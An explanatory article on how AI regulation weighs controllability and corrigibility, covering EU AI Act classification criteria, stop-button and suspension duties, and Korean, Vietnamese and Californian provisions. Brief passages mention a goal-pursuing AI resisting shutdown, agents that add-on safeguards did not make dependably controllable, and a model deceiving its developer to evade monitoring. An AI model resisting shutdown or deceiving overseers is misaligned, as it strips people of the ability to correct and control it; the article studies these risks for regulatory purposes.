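# Controllability and corrigibility of AI systems as a factor in regulation: what evidence of safety mechanisms should count

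## Control, correction and reliability as things a regulator can weigh

Controllability is the degree to which people can stop, limit, redirect or override an artificial intelligence (AI) system while it runs. Corrigibility, as AI researchers usually use the word, is a system's property of accepting correction, modification and shutdown without working against them. Both matter to regulators because some AI laws set stricter requirements for riskier systems, and a system that its operators can halt and repair is less risky, other things being equal. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding this consideration to the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, as a factor in deciding which systems count as high-risk and are therefore subject to the Act's main duties. The final law kept only part of the proposal.

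### Control, reliability and correction

The red stop button on an escalator is a simple example of control. Somebody sees a scarf caught in the steps and presses the button, and the motor stops. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, sets out the same two conditions for AI. The system must show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Under the specification, the controller may be a person or another piece of software, but it is always outside the system.

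Stopping a system can itself cause harm. An escalator that halts abruptly, for example, may throw people down the steps. Engineers therefore look for a safe state, a condition into which operators can bring a system without the stop causing harm. For software halfway through moving money between two accounts, the safe state may be the end of the transfer or its beginning, and freezing in the middle would be the worst choice. ISO/IEC define the term more strictly, as a state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and they count any uncertain state as unsafe. Under that definition, a system doing useful work with its control link down is already in an unsafe state, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

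Control gets harder with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as code, browsers and accounts. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define a controllable system as one that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain while it runs, and that otherwise still does its ordinary work. Without that last condition, a system that never did anything would qualify. They argue that good behaviour on average does not show that a system will yield when told to. In their tests, add-on safeguards made agents somewhat safer but not dependably controllable. The test tasks were deliberately dangerous, so the results are evidence of whether safeguards hold under strain, but little evidence of how often ordinary use goes wrong.

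Reliability is separate from control and correction. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an engineering standard's definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Reliability under one set of conditions may not carry over to another. Someone whose car starts every morning in July has learned little about whether it will start in January. A system can also be reliable without an off switch, or have an excellent off switch and still fail constantly. Control matters when reliability fails, and NIST notes that people may need to intervene when a system cannot detect or correct its own errors.

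When a payroll office underpays someone in March, it corrects the result by making up the difference in April, and corrects the cause by fixing the formula so that May's pay is right. The word "corrigibility" covers both kinds of correction.

Corrigibility can refer to a system, such as the formula in payroll software, or to an outcome, such as the pay an employee receives. A system is corrigible if people can change it, retrain it or shut it down without the system resisting. Resistance is an unlikely problem in payroll software but a serious question for advanced AI, because a system that pursues a goal may have reason to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from reaching the goal. An outcome is corrigible to the degree that people can correct or reverse it afterwards. Only this second sense remains in the final AI Act. An office can repay a wrongly refused benefit, though perhaps too late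 to save the claimant's tenancy, whereas nobody can recall a leaked medical file.

An AI system can be corrigible even if its outcomes are not, and vice versa. An AI assistant may accept every instruction and stop as soon as its user tells it to, but it can't take back a medical file it emailed a second earlier. A film recommender may be impossible to adjust, but a bad recommendation only wastes a viewer's evening. When a company's submission uses the word "corrigible", a regulator therefore needs to know whether the company means the system or its outcomes, since evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

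Outcomes also differ in how long they stay reversible. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the example of bank fraud, which a bank sometimes blocks as it happens and sometimes discovers later, but still in time to reverse the payment. They use "control" for measures that prevent a failure before or during operation, and mostly reserve "oversight" for detecting failures, remedying them and giving firms reasons to avoid future ones. Remedying a failure afterwards depends on somebody noticing it while the harm is still small enough to undo.

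The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, considers how easily an agent's actions can be reversed. An agent that schedules meetings can reschedule them, but email sent outside the organisation is hard to undo. So is signing a contract or making a sale, since other people begin to rely on it. The framework includes an account from Dayos, an automation company, which sorted its internal IT requests by the severity of a possible mistake, its reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were rated low in severity and fully reversible, and the agent handles them without an engineer, subject to an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent may diagnose the problem, but an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining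 10%, which include security changes. This is one company describing its own practice, but it shows that reversibility influenced how much freedom a company gave a system.

### Available, used, effective

When a company tells a regulator that its system has a stop mechanism, the regulator does not yet know whether the mechanism is available, used and effective. It is available if it exists and someone could activate it. It is used if the company has installed it, switched it on and staffed it, and people invoke it when they need it. It is effective if it does what its makers intended when someone invokes it.

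Suppose a benefits office runs an AI system that refuses claims it scores as fraudulent, and the supplier has built in a pause function. The function is available, but for the office to use it, someone on duty must have the login and the authority, and must pause the system when the refusals start to look strange. The pause is effective only if it stops the refusals, including letters already in the print queue. The office could fail on use or effectiveness and still truthfully say the system has a pause function.

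Published guidance tends to run availability and use together. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the voluntary framework that lists desired outcomes, mechanisms to override or deactivate a misbehaving system should be "in place and applied", and the people responsible should know that they are. Effectiveness appears under a different heading, as something organisations should assess regularly. (NIST is now revising the framework.)

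Regulators outside AI have made similar distinctions for years. The PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the United States, had a 2006 rule, since replaced, on judging whether a financial control was effective in operation. Auditors had to establish that the control had operated as designed and that the person performing it had the authority and qualifications to do so properly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's programme for preventing wrongdoing is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and gives it enough resources and power to function, and whether it works in practice. These questions do not exactly match availability, use and effectiveness, since a well-designed programme has to do more than exist, but prosecutors following this guidance would look beyond a company's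 written policy.

Each question needs different evidence. Technical documents can show that a pause function exists. Duty rosters, access rights and logs show whether anyone uses it, and only a test or a real emergency shows whether it works.

### Inherent and residual risk

Auditors and risk managers distinguish inherent risk, which a system poses without safeguards, from residual risk, which remains with safeguards in place. Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its size. A surgical robot has a high inherent risk but may have a modest residual risk.

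A simple calculation connects this to the three questions. Let *H* be the number of harmful errors a system would cause in a year with no safeguard, *u* the share of those errors in which staff invoke the safeguard in time, and *e* the share of those interventions that succeed. The harm that remains is then

*H* × (1 − *u* × *e*).

Suppose a system makes 100 harmful errors a year and has an override that works nine times in ten. If staff invoke it every time, 10 errors remain. If they invoke it half the time, 55 remain. If they never invoke it, all 100 remain, even though the override is still available. A regulator who judges the override by its 90% success rate implicitly assumes that staff always invoke it (*u* = 1).

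Canadian federal departments must score the risks and safeguards of their automated decision systems using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire. Sixty-five questions about risk produce a raw score of up to 169 points, and 41 questions about mitigation produce a separate score of up to 77. The department deducts 15% from the raw score only if the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum. The result places the system in one of four impact levels, from little impact to very high.

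A system with 90 raw points scores 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III, high impact. With 62 mitigation points its score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and it moves to Level II, but with 61 it stays in Level III. The credit is small and all-or-nothing, and a system with a raw score above about 90% remains in the top level however good its safeguards are. This caution seems sensible when the evidence consists of a department's answers about itself.

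The rule for handling unknown answers is less cautious. Departments that do not know the answer to a question choose the option with the lowest score. On a mitigation question this loses them credit, as it should, but on a risk question it makes the system look safer. Under ISO/IEC's rule, by contrast, an uncertain state is treated as unsafe.

The Canadian score counts reversibility and the duration of a decision's effects as part of risk, and IMDA also lists reversibility among the factors that determine how severe a failure would be. Both therefore treat whether an outcome can be corrected as part of inherent risk, whereas a pause function would be a safeguard that reduces that risk. The distinction is blurry, because reversibility can itself depend on safeguards. A refused benefit is reversible partly because an office can pay the money back, and partly because an appeals process finds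 the mistake. Without appeals staff, the same refusal would be permanent for most claimants.

### Three points at which the factor can count

A regulator, here including legislators and courts, can consider control and correction when deciding which systems fall under strict rules. Canada's 15% deduction does this, and so did the European Parliament's proposal. This approach can keep regulation proportionate, since a system that people can easily stop and correct may not need the strictest rules. But if a stop mechanism exempts a system from those rules, the company also escapes the requirement to keep the mechanism working.

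A regulator can also consider the same factor when deciding what strictly regulated systems must have. In this case a stop mechanism does not qualify a system for lighter regulation, because it is required. In Canada the impact level determines, among other things, how much people must be involved in decisions and what kind of peer review a system needs. Carrying out those measures does not lower the level, which only a new assessment can change. A department therefore cannot meet a requirement and then cite its compliance as a reason to drop it.

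The last opportunity to weigh safeguards comes after harm, when a prosecutor, court or agency judges what a company did. The Justice Department's three questions apply at this stage. Investigators may by then have logs, witnesses and an actual failure to examine, so they can ask whether anyone pressed the stop button and what happened next. But hindsight can lead them to judge a safeguard too harshly, since even a good one will sometimes fail.

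The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into service. Answers at the design stage can describe only what the department intends to build, so later decisions are based on better evidence.

### Easy to describe, hard to prove

Manheim and Homewood point out that a company's statement that "a human reviews every decision" demonstrates nothing, because some organisations add a person to an automated process only as a formality, without the time or authority to disagree. They want developers to state the risk each measure addresses, the conditions it depends on, the ways it can fail and the plan for reviewing it, and to share that account with the public or outside reviewers. Without this, they argue, a claim of control looks the same as "safety-washing", the appearance of safety without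 the substance. Their proposal makes claims specific enough to check, though a company can still give a dishonest account.

ISO/IEC hold that people can test the effectiveness of control, and IMDA advise organisations to attempt forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions hold. But tests take place under chosen conditions, and NIST warn that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. NIST also describe a lack of agreement on robust ways to measure AI risk, and add that failing to measure a risk does not make it either high or low. A company with no test results has therefore shown neither that its system is dangerous nor that it deserves credit.

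Evidence that a safety mechanism works can also become outdated. People who approve an agent's actions all day grow tired of alerts and start to trust the agent, so IMDA recommends auditing human oversight over time and tracking how often reviewers overrule the system and how quickly they respond. A change of use can make the evidence outdated immediately. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take the wheel when rain obscures the sensors. Thorough tests might show that this arrangement works, but they would no longer apply if the operator started using the car to drive children to school, because the children couldn't take over.

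## How the EU AI Act counts correctability when it classifies systems

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose, so software that ranks job applicants is high-risk however careful its maker has been. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into the high-risk class. One covers AI systems that are products such as lifts, toys or medical devices, or safety components of them, if the product has to pass an assessment by an outside body. The other is Annex III, a list of use cases in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. The Commission, the EU's executive body, considers correctability when it decides whether to change that list.

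### The power to change the list

Article 7 empowers the Commission to add, modify or remove use cases through delegated acts, which are rules it can adopt under an existing law without needing a new one. Under the final text, available in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, the Commission can add a use case only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from use cases already on the list. The Commission can remove a use case only if it no longer poses any significant risk and its removal would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

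To judge the risk, the European Commission must consider eleven criteria, (a) to (k). Most concern the use case and the people it affects, including how widespread the use is, what harm it has already done and whether people can opt out. Criterion (d) covers how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override a harmful decision. Criterion (i) covers how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, and (k) covers whether existing EU law already provides effective redress or prevention. The Act does not weight the criteria. In its first review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission claims "a certain margin of discretion" in applying them.

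All of this applies to use cases, not individual products. A company whose CV-ranking software has an excellent override cannot use Article 7 to get that product exempted. The override counts only as part of the assessment of CV-ranking software as a whole, including products that have no override.

### Three versions of the test

In 2021 the Commission proposed one criterion on correction, which was how easily an outcome can be reversed. In June 2023 Parliament widened it and added separate criteria on technical mechanisms and human override. The European Parliament (2024) published its amendments beside the Commission's wording. The table compares both versions with the Act as adopted in 2024.

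| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing an outcome | Whether it is easily reversible | Whether it is easily reversible or remedied (Amendment 251) | Whether it is easily corrigible or reversible, given the technical solutions available (i) |
| Outcomes that never count as easy to undo | Any with an impact on health or safety | Adverse ones for health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy or the rule of law (Amendment 251) | Adverse ones for health, safety or fundamental rights (i) |
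| Mechanisms for controlling and correcting the system | No criterion | Availability and use of effective mechanisms (Amendment 252) | No separate criterion |
| Autonomy | No criterion | Extent of autonomous action (Amendment 245) | Same (d) |
| Human override | No criterion | Extent of human oversight, and possibility of override (Amendment 254) | Possibility of override (d) |
| Benefits of the system | No criterion | Their size and likelihood (Amendment 253) | Same (j) |
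| Existing EU law | Effective redress and prevention | Same, reworded (Amendment 255) | Effective redress and prevention (k) |

Amendment 252, the broadest of Parliament's additions, concerned the "availability and use of effective technical solutions and mechanisms" for controlling an AI system, keeping it reliable and correcting it. The final criterion (i) concerns the outcome rather than the system itself.

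Suppose schools use AI to mark essays, and the supplier finds that the software penalises regional spellings but can retrain it in an afternoon. Under Amendment 252 that would have counted in favour of such systems, because they are corrigible. Under criterion (i) the Commission would instead consider whether anyone can correct the marks already awarded. If the essays are still on file, the software can mark them again overnight, which is a technical solution for correcting the outcome, but if universities have already filled their places using the old marks, the new marks come too late to affect admissions.

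The word "use" also disappeared. Under criterion (i) the Commission considers which technical solutions are available, but no wording directs it to find out whether anyone has installed or operates them. Similarly, Parliament had included both the extent of human oversight, which is a matter of practice, and the possibility of overriding a decision, but only the possibility of overriding remains.

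The Commission would have had to do laborious research in offices across 27 countries to establish how a whole class of systems is used in practice. But without that information, it could give credit for an override that staff never use.

The final article drops the word "effective" from the criterion on technical solutions but keeps it in the one on existing law. The Commission must therefore consider whether a legal complaints procedure is effective, but it has no explicit instruction to consider whether a software tool for correcting errors is. It could still do so under the word "easily", because an outcome is not easy to correct if the available tools routinely fail to correct it. The Commission's first review does not discuss this. The final article also leaves out reliability, which Parliament had listed alongside control and corrigibility.

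It is unclear why the negotiators made these changes. Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, worked out the final text in closed meetings. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note prepared for one of these meetings, records that talks on the classification mechanism were inconclusive in early October 2023 and that the negotiators agreed on it on 24 October. Its account of the talks includes no reason for the new wording of Article 7. A compromise version, in Algolia's *Article 7*, already joins override to autonomy and includes the word "corrigible" but still has the old numbering, so the wording predates the final renumbering. The negotiators may have distrusted promises of control, or they may only have wanted fewer overlapping criteria, but neither document contains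 evidence for either explanation.

### Harms that never count as easy to correct

Under criterion (i) of the final Act, an outcome with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights cannot count as easily corrigible or reversible. The Commission's 2021 version excluded only outcomes affecting health or safety, so a wrongly refused benefit, which might infringe someone's rights without injuring them, could still have counted as easily reversible.

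The exclusion may leave the criterion with very little effect. Article 7 addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the exclusion covers the same three things. Any harm serious enough to put a use case on the list therefore cannot count as easy to correct, however good the correction process is. Fundamental rights are also broad, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and personal data as well as life and liberty.

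The criterion can be read to cover more cases. Staff sometimes catch an error before it has any adverse impact, as when a clerk notices a mistaken fraud flag before anyone stops a payment. If the outcome is the flag, it hasn't hurt anyone yet, and the ease of deleting it could count. On this reading, the Commission would give credit for correction before harm occurs but not for repair afterwards. That would be a sensible distinction because repair often comes too late, but the reading is untested.

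### Tenant screening as a candidate

Landlords and letting agents use software to score people who apply for a flat. Respondents to a 2025 consultation told the European Commission that Annex III did not clearly cover this, and the Commission is now monitoring it. The respondents raised it under essential services, an area that already includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If tenant screening falls within that area, the Commission would have to decide whether its risks are at least as great as those of uses such as credit scoring.

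Under criterion (d), the software would probably get some credit because a letting agent can ignore a score and offer the flat to anyone. But an agent with sixty applicants may telephone the five at the top of the ranking and never look at the rest, even though the agent could override the software for all sixty. Parliament's version, which included the extent of human oversight, would have given the Commission a clearer reason to consider the other fifty-five applicants.

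Under criterion (i), the software would get no credit for being easy to correct when it makes the errors that matter most. Say it confuses an applicant with a stranger of the same name who has unpaid debts. Once she points this out, the agent can correct the record and produce a new score within seconds, but by then someone else has signed the lease. The exclusion would probably apply anyway, because a refusal based on false personal data or on discrimination affects a fundamental right.

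Under criterion (k), the Commission would consider the protections EU law already provides. People have a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and racial discrimination in access to housing is illegal. These protections count if they are effective, which is doubtful for applicants who never learn that software scored them. Claims for damages don't count, so they would not help keep tenant screening off the list.

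The remaining criteria mostly favour listing tenant screening. Applicants cannot easily opt out if most agents in a city use the same software, and landlords usually have more power than applicants. The benefits, such as faster lettings, and the lack of evidence about harm weigh against listing. The Commission plans to gather data on actual harms in this area before deciding whether to amend the list. So far, the lack of evidence has done more to keep tenant screening off the list than anyone's ability to override a score.

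### The first review and the postponed rules

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to review Annex III every year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that the Commission had missed its August 2025 deadline for the first review. The Commission issued the review on 20 May 2026 and proposed no change to the list. It had consulted national governments, many of which thought changes premature, and received 547 responses to its public consultation. It had also sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. About 30% deserved a closer look, and a third of those, roughly 380, were likely to fall within Annex III's areas.

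The European Commission left software for independent learning off the list because it found limited evidence of harm, and AI used in granting driving or firearms licences because it found scant evidence that this use justified high-risk status. It also left out therapy chatbots, noting that other rules already apply to some of them. It judged that cameras that detect traffic offences pose less risk than the police systems already on the list, mainly because administrative offences have less intrusive consequences than criminal ones. A traffic fine is also about as easy to reverse as any official decision, since the authority can refund it, but the Commission did not mention this. None of its reasons for excluding particular use cases relied on human override or ease of correction.

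The evidence would have made such reasoning difficult. The incident database publishes short summaries based mostly on media reports, and the Commission acknowledges that these summaries do not always allow a precise evaluation. A newspaper story about a wrongful arrest is unlikely to record whether the officer could have overruled the software, let alone how often officers do.

The Commission appears not to have used its Article 7 power so far. The next review is due in 2026, also before the high-risk rules apply. Those rules were to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the use cases in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the agreed text, the Council of the European Union's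 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers postponed the rules because technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise companies and check their products. Until the rules apply, the Commission will have little experience of how well providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed, meet the Act's requirements for human control.

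### Human involvement in the draft guidelines

A more immediate question for companies is whether their own system is high-risk. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this on 19 May 2026, more than three months late. Officials had wanted more time to provide legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*.

Under the draft, human involvement does not affect a system's classification because, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, it cannot change the system's purpose or the area in which people will use it. A recruiter who reads every CV after the software has ranked it is still using a high-risk system. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status. The possibility of override can therefore help keep a use case off the list, but it does not take an individual system out of the high-risk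 class once its use case is listed.

A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3). Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, lists the four grounds in the draft:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
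- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

One of these exemptions mentions human review, but the exemptions depend on how little the system contributes to a decision, not on how easily it can be stopped. Software that puts CVs into a uniform layout may qualify, but a pause button would not be enough to qualify software that ranks them. The Commission also wants authorities to read the exemptions narrowly and assess connected systems as a whole, so a company cannot avoid the rules by dividing a hiring agent into several smaller programs.

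The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended its consultation on them to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. In early December 2026 the guidelines still appeared to be in draft.

### Should safeguards affect the class?

The draft guidelines classify a system roughly by its inherent risk. The main argument for this approach is that counting safeguards would be circular, because a safeguard that took a system out of the high-risk class would also release the provider from the duty to keep that safeguard.

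Suppose a system counts as high-risk if it causes more than 50 harmful errors a year. Without an override it would cause 100. Staff invoke the override for 90% of errors, and it works 90% of the time, so only 19 errors remain and the system is not high-risk. The company then has no duty to keep staff monitoring the system, and it cuts their number. The remaining staff invoke the override for only 40% of errors, which leaves 64. The system is now high-risk again, but the company has already stopped complying with the rules for high-risk systems, and a regulator may not find out until people complain.

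The problem is worse for a list of use cases, because removing one benefits every provider of that use case. If the Commission removed CV-ranking because today's providers had good overrides, next year's entrants could sell CV-ranking software with none. The second condition for removal offers some protection, because where risks have fallen through compliance with the Act, removing the use case would end the Act's duties and probably lower the overall level of protection. Similarly, if the Commission declines to add a use case because people can override the systems, the high-risk rules do not require providers to preserve that ability.

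The objection to classifying systems by inherent risk is mainly about the burden of compliance. Providers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce the risks of each product, write detailed technical documentation, show that the product conforms to the rules and register it in an EU database. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation can take on these duties without having developed the underlying technology, for example by creating an agent to sift CVs. A charity that uses such an agent for thirty applications a year, and still reads all thirty, could face the same kinds of duty as a recruitment company that reads almost none of its thousands. In the 2026 amendments, lawmakers acknowledged that the burden was heavier than expected, though they blamed the late standards and national bodies. Classification by inherent risk also doesn't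 lighten the rules for a company that builds a better override than the law requires.

Some of this cost pays for evidence. The charity already has its safeguard, so much of the extra work is documenting it, and without documents a regulator cannot distinguish a charity that reads every application from one that only says it does. The circularity argument seems stronger for a list of whole use cases, because the Commission would be giving credit to providers it has never examined. The cost objection is a better reason to reduce particular duties than to change the class. The 2026 amendments take this approach for some regulated products. The Commission may limit specific requirements of the AI Act where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the product can remain high-risk without its maker doing the same work twice.

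EU lawmakers also give credit for safeguards in a way that avoids the same loop. The 2026 amendments ban AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the agreed text in the Council of the European Union's document, the ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, and providers must also respond when people get around them. These conditions resemble the terms "use" and "effective" in Amendment 252. The credit lasts only while the safeguards are in place, because a provider that let them lapse would come under the ban.

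## Laws that require a way to stop an AI system

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must build in a way for people to stop it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding stop requirement. Three of the seven apply to an AI system in operation: the AI Act, an older Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's AI law. The other four apply to a service or to someone's use of a system. Chinese regulators, for example, can order a company to suspend a chatbot service.

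Perez, a law professor, surveyed instruments mainly meant to govern AI. A provision counted if it lets a public authority order a halt, requires a company to halt a system, or requires that a system be capable of halting. Provisions for blocking a single abusive user did not count. The survey does not cover all law on stopping AI, because it leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as a Texas rule requiring officials to suspend or restrict driverless vehicles in unsafe condition.

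The ratio of seven to forty also depends on how one counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which contains a stop requirement, and counting them as one entry would make the ratio seven to twenty-eight. About ten others are voluntary standards, pledges and company policies, which could not impose a binding duty. More important than the count, none of the seven fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when a system may start again.

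The table compares the main provisions, including three American ones that are not among the seven.

| Provision | What must exist | Who can stop the system | Trigger | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A stop button or similar procedure | The overseer whom the deployer assigns | None specified | Documents and tests before sale |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Nothing further | The deployer, for its own use | Reason to think that use as instructed may pose a risk | Notice to the provider and regulator |
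| AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | Nothing further | The Commission, through the model's provider | The Commission's judgement | None specified |
| Korea, Article 60 of the 2020 law | Nothing binding | Heads of central agencies, by request | Imminent harm to life or body | None specified |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Nothing specific | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | Notice to the authority |
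| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Full shutdown capability | The developer | Conditions it sets in advance | A written protocol |
| California SB 53 | No stop capability | Nobody under this law | None | A published framework and incident reports |
| US H.R. 9917 (a bill) | Four stop capabilities | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security by order | A covered incident, for an order | Checks after an order |

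### The stop button in the AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it "interrupt the system through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act qualifies its whole list of oversight abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to argue that its system needs less.

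Suppose an ambulance service uses AI to rank emergency calls, which is one of the high-risk uses in Annex III. A dispatcher sees strange rankings and presses stop. If the software freezes, the callers in its queue may wait without anyone knowing they are there. A safer design would pass the queue to the dispatchers in order of arrival. Both designs have a stop button, but only the second plausibly reaches a safe state. Perez points out that the Act does not define "safe state", so for now the provider has to decide what the term means for its own product.

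The overseer works for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, so the Act partly regulates the use of the stop button as well as its availability. But no public authority can press the button or order the overseer to press it. A national regulator that finds a risk can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a deadline of at most 15 working days, and can act itself if the company does not. Recall includes disabling a system that customers already use, so the regulator can get the system stopped this way. If the regulator allows the full 15 working days, though, the ambulance service could go on using the faulty rankings for three weeks.

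Providers prove compliance partly through documents. They must assess the oversight measures that the system needs in the technical file and explain them to the deployer in the instructions. Article 9 also requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, and test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. These tests must show that the system meets the Act's other technical requirements, including the stop procedure in Article 14, so a provider that never tested its stop button would struggle to show that it had complied.

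Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires a high-risk system to withstand faults and errors as far as possible, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. This matters for the stop button because a fault that disables the ranking software could disable its controls too. The system must also resist outsiders who try to change how it behaves. A recital, which helps to interpret the Act but isn't binding, adds that a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override.

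Articles 9, 14 and 15 together come closer to requiring an effective stop than Article 14 does alone. But they set no schedule for retesting the stop after the system is sold, and for most uses in Annex III, providers will assess their own compliance once the postponed rules apply.

### Suspending use and withdrawing a model

Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend their use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. They must also tell the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. If the ambulance service noticed, for instance, that the software ranked strokes too low when callers had slurred speech, it would have to stop using the software even if no one had yet been harmed.

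The duty depends on the deployer spotting the pattern. Dispatchers see one call at a time, while the provider knows how it trained the software and writes the instructions. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger because the regulated company decides whether the condition for stopping is met. Stopping also burdens the deployer, and an ambulance service short of dispatchers may be slow to conclude that it has reason for concern.

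A suspension under Article 26(5) stops only that deployer's use. The ambulance service in the next region can keep using the system until it notices the fault, or until the provider or a regulator acts. Article 20 separately requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system it has reason to think breaks the Act. Each company must notify others in the supply chain, but Perez found no duty on anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

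The duty to act can also fall on a company that is poorly placed to carry it out. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, normally becomes the legal provider. The original developer may still run the underlying model on its own servers. The developer must cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that under the Act this help is meant for showing that the product conforms to the rules. Companies would need to settle in their contracts who responds to emergencies outside working hours.

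A separate rule, Article 93(1)(c), lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is called a request, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because many products may depend on one model, a single request could have far wider effects than an order against one ambulance system.

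This power covers a model's presence on the market, and the Act does not require the provider to build a stop mechanism in advance. A provider can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot retrieve copies that users have downloaded. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its most serious risks are not acceptable. Under the code, those risks include people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, but each company itself judges whether the risks are acceptable.

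### The Korean and Vietnamese provisions

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for an "emergency shutdown" since 2020. Under Article 60, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, user or service provider to activate it when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. This trigger is unusually good because officials can act before anyone is hurt, without waiting for the company to admit a problem.

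The weak point is that companies have no duty to build a shutdown mechanism. The science minister may publish details of the protective measures that systems should have, including emergency shutdown, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. A company without a switch might therefore cite its absence as good cause for not complying with the duty to use one. Perez also doubts that the arrangement would work in an emergency, because it spreads the power across the whole central government without a dedicated body.

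Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, does not fill the gap. It requires companies to manage risks and respond to safety accidents, and requires human oversight of high-impact systems. The minister can order a company to stop violating these duties, but only after an investigation. The Act mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision on funding research into how to implement it.

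Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect in March 2026. Article 12 requires developers and providers to promptly fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. State agencies can also require suspension or recall when necessary. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national law in the survey because it specifies roles for both the company and the government. As in Korea, though, the provision does not require a tested stop mechanism, and it applies only after a serious incident.

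Under Article 35 of the Vietnamese law, the state can also suspend or terminate a system that it judges to pose a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. This power covers only systems that were already running when the law took effect, and only during the extra time they have to comply, which ends in March 2027 for most systems and in September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance.

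### From shutdown to reporting in California

California's legislature passed a much more direct requirement, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly and fully shut down a model's training, the model itself and any derivatives they controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too.

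California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, does not require a way to stop an AI system. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

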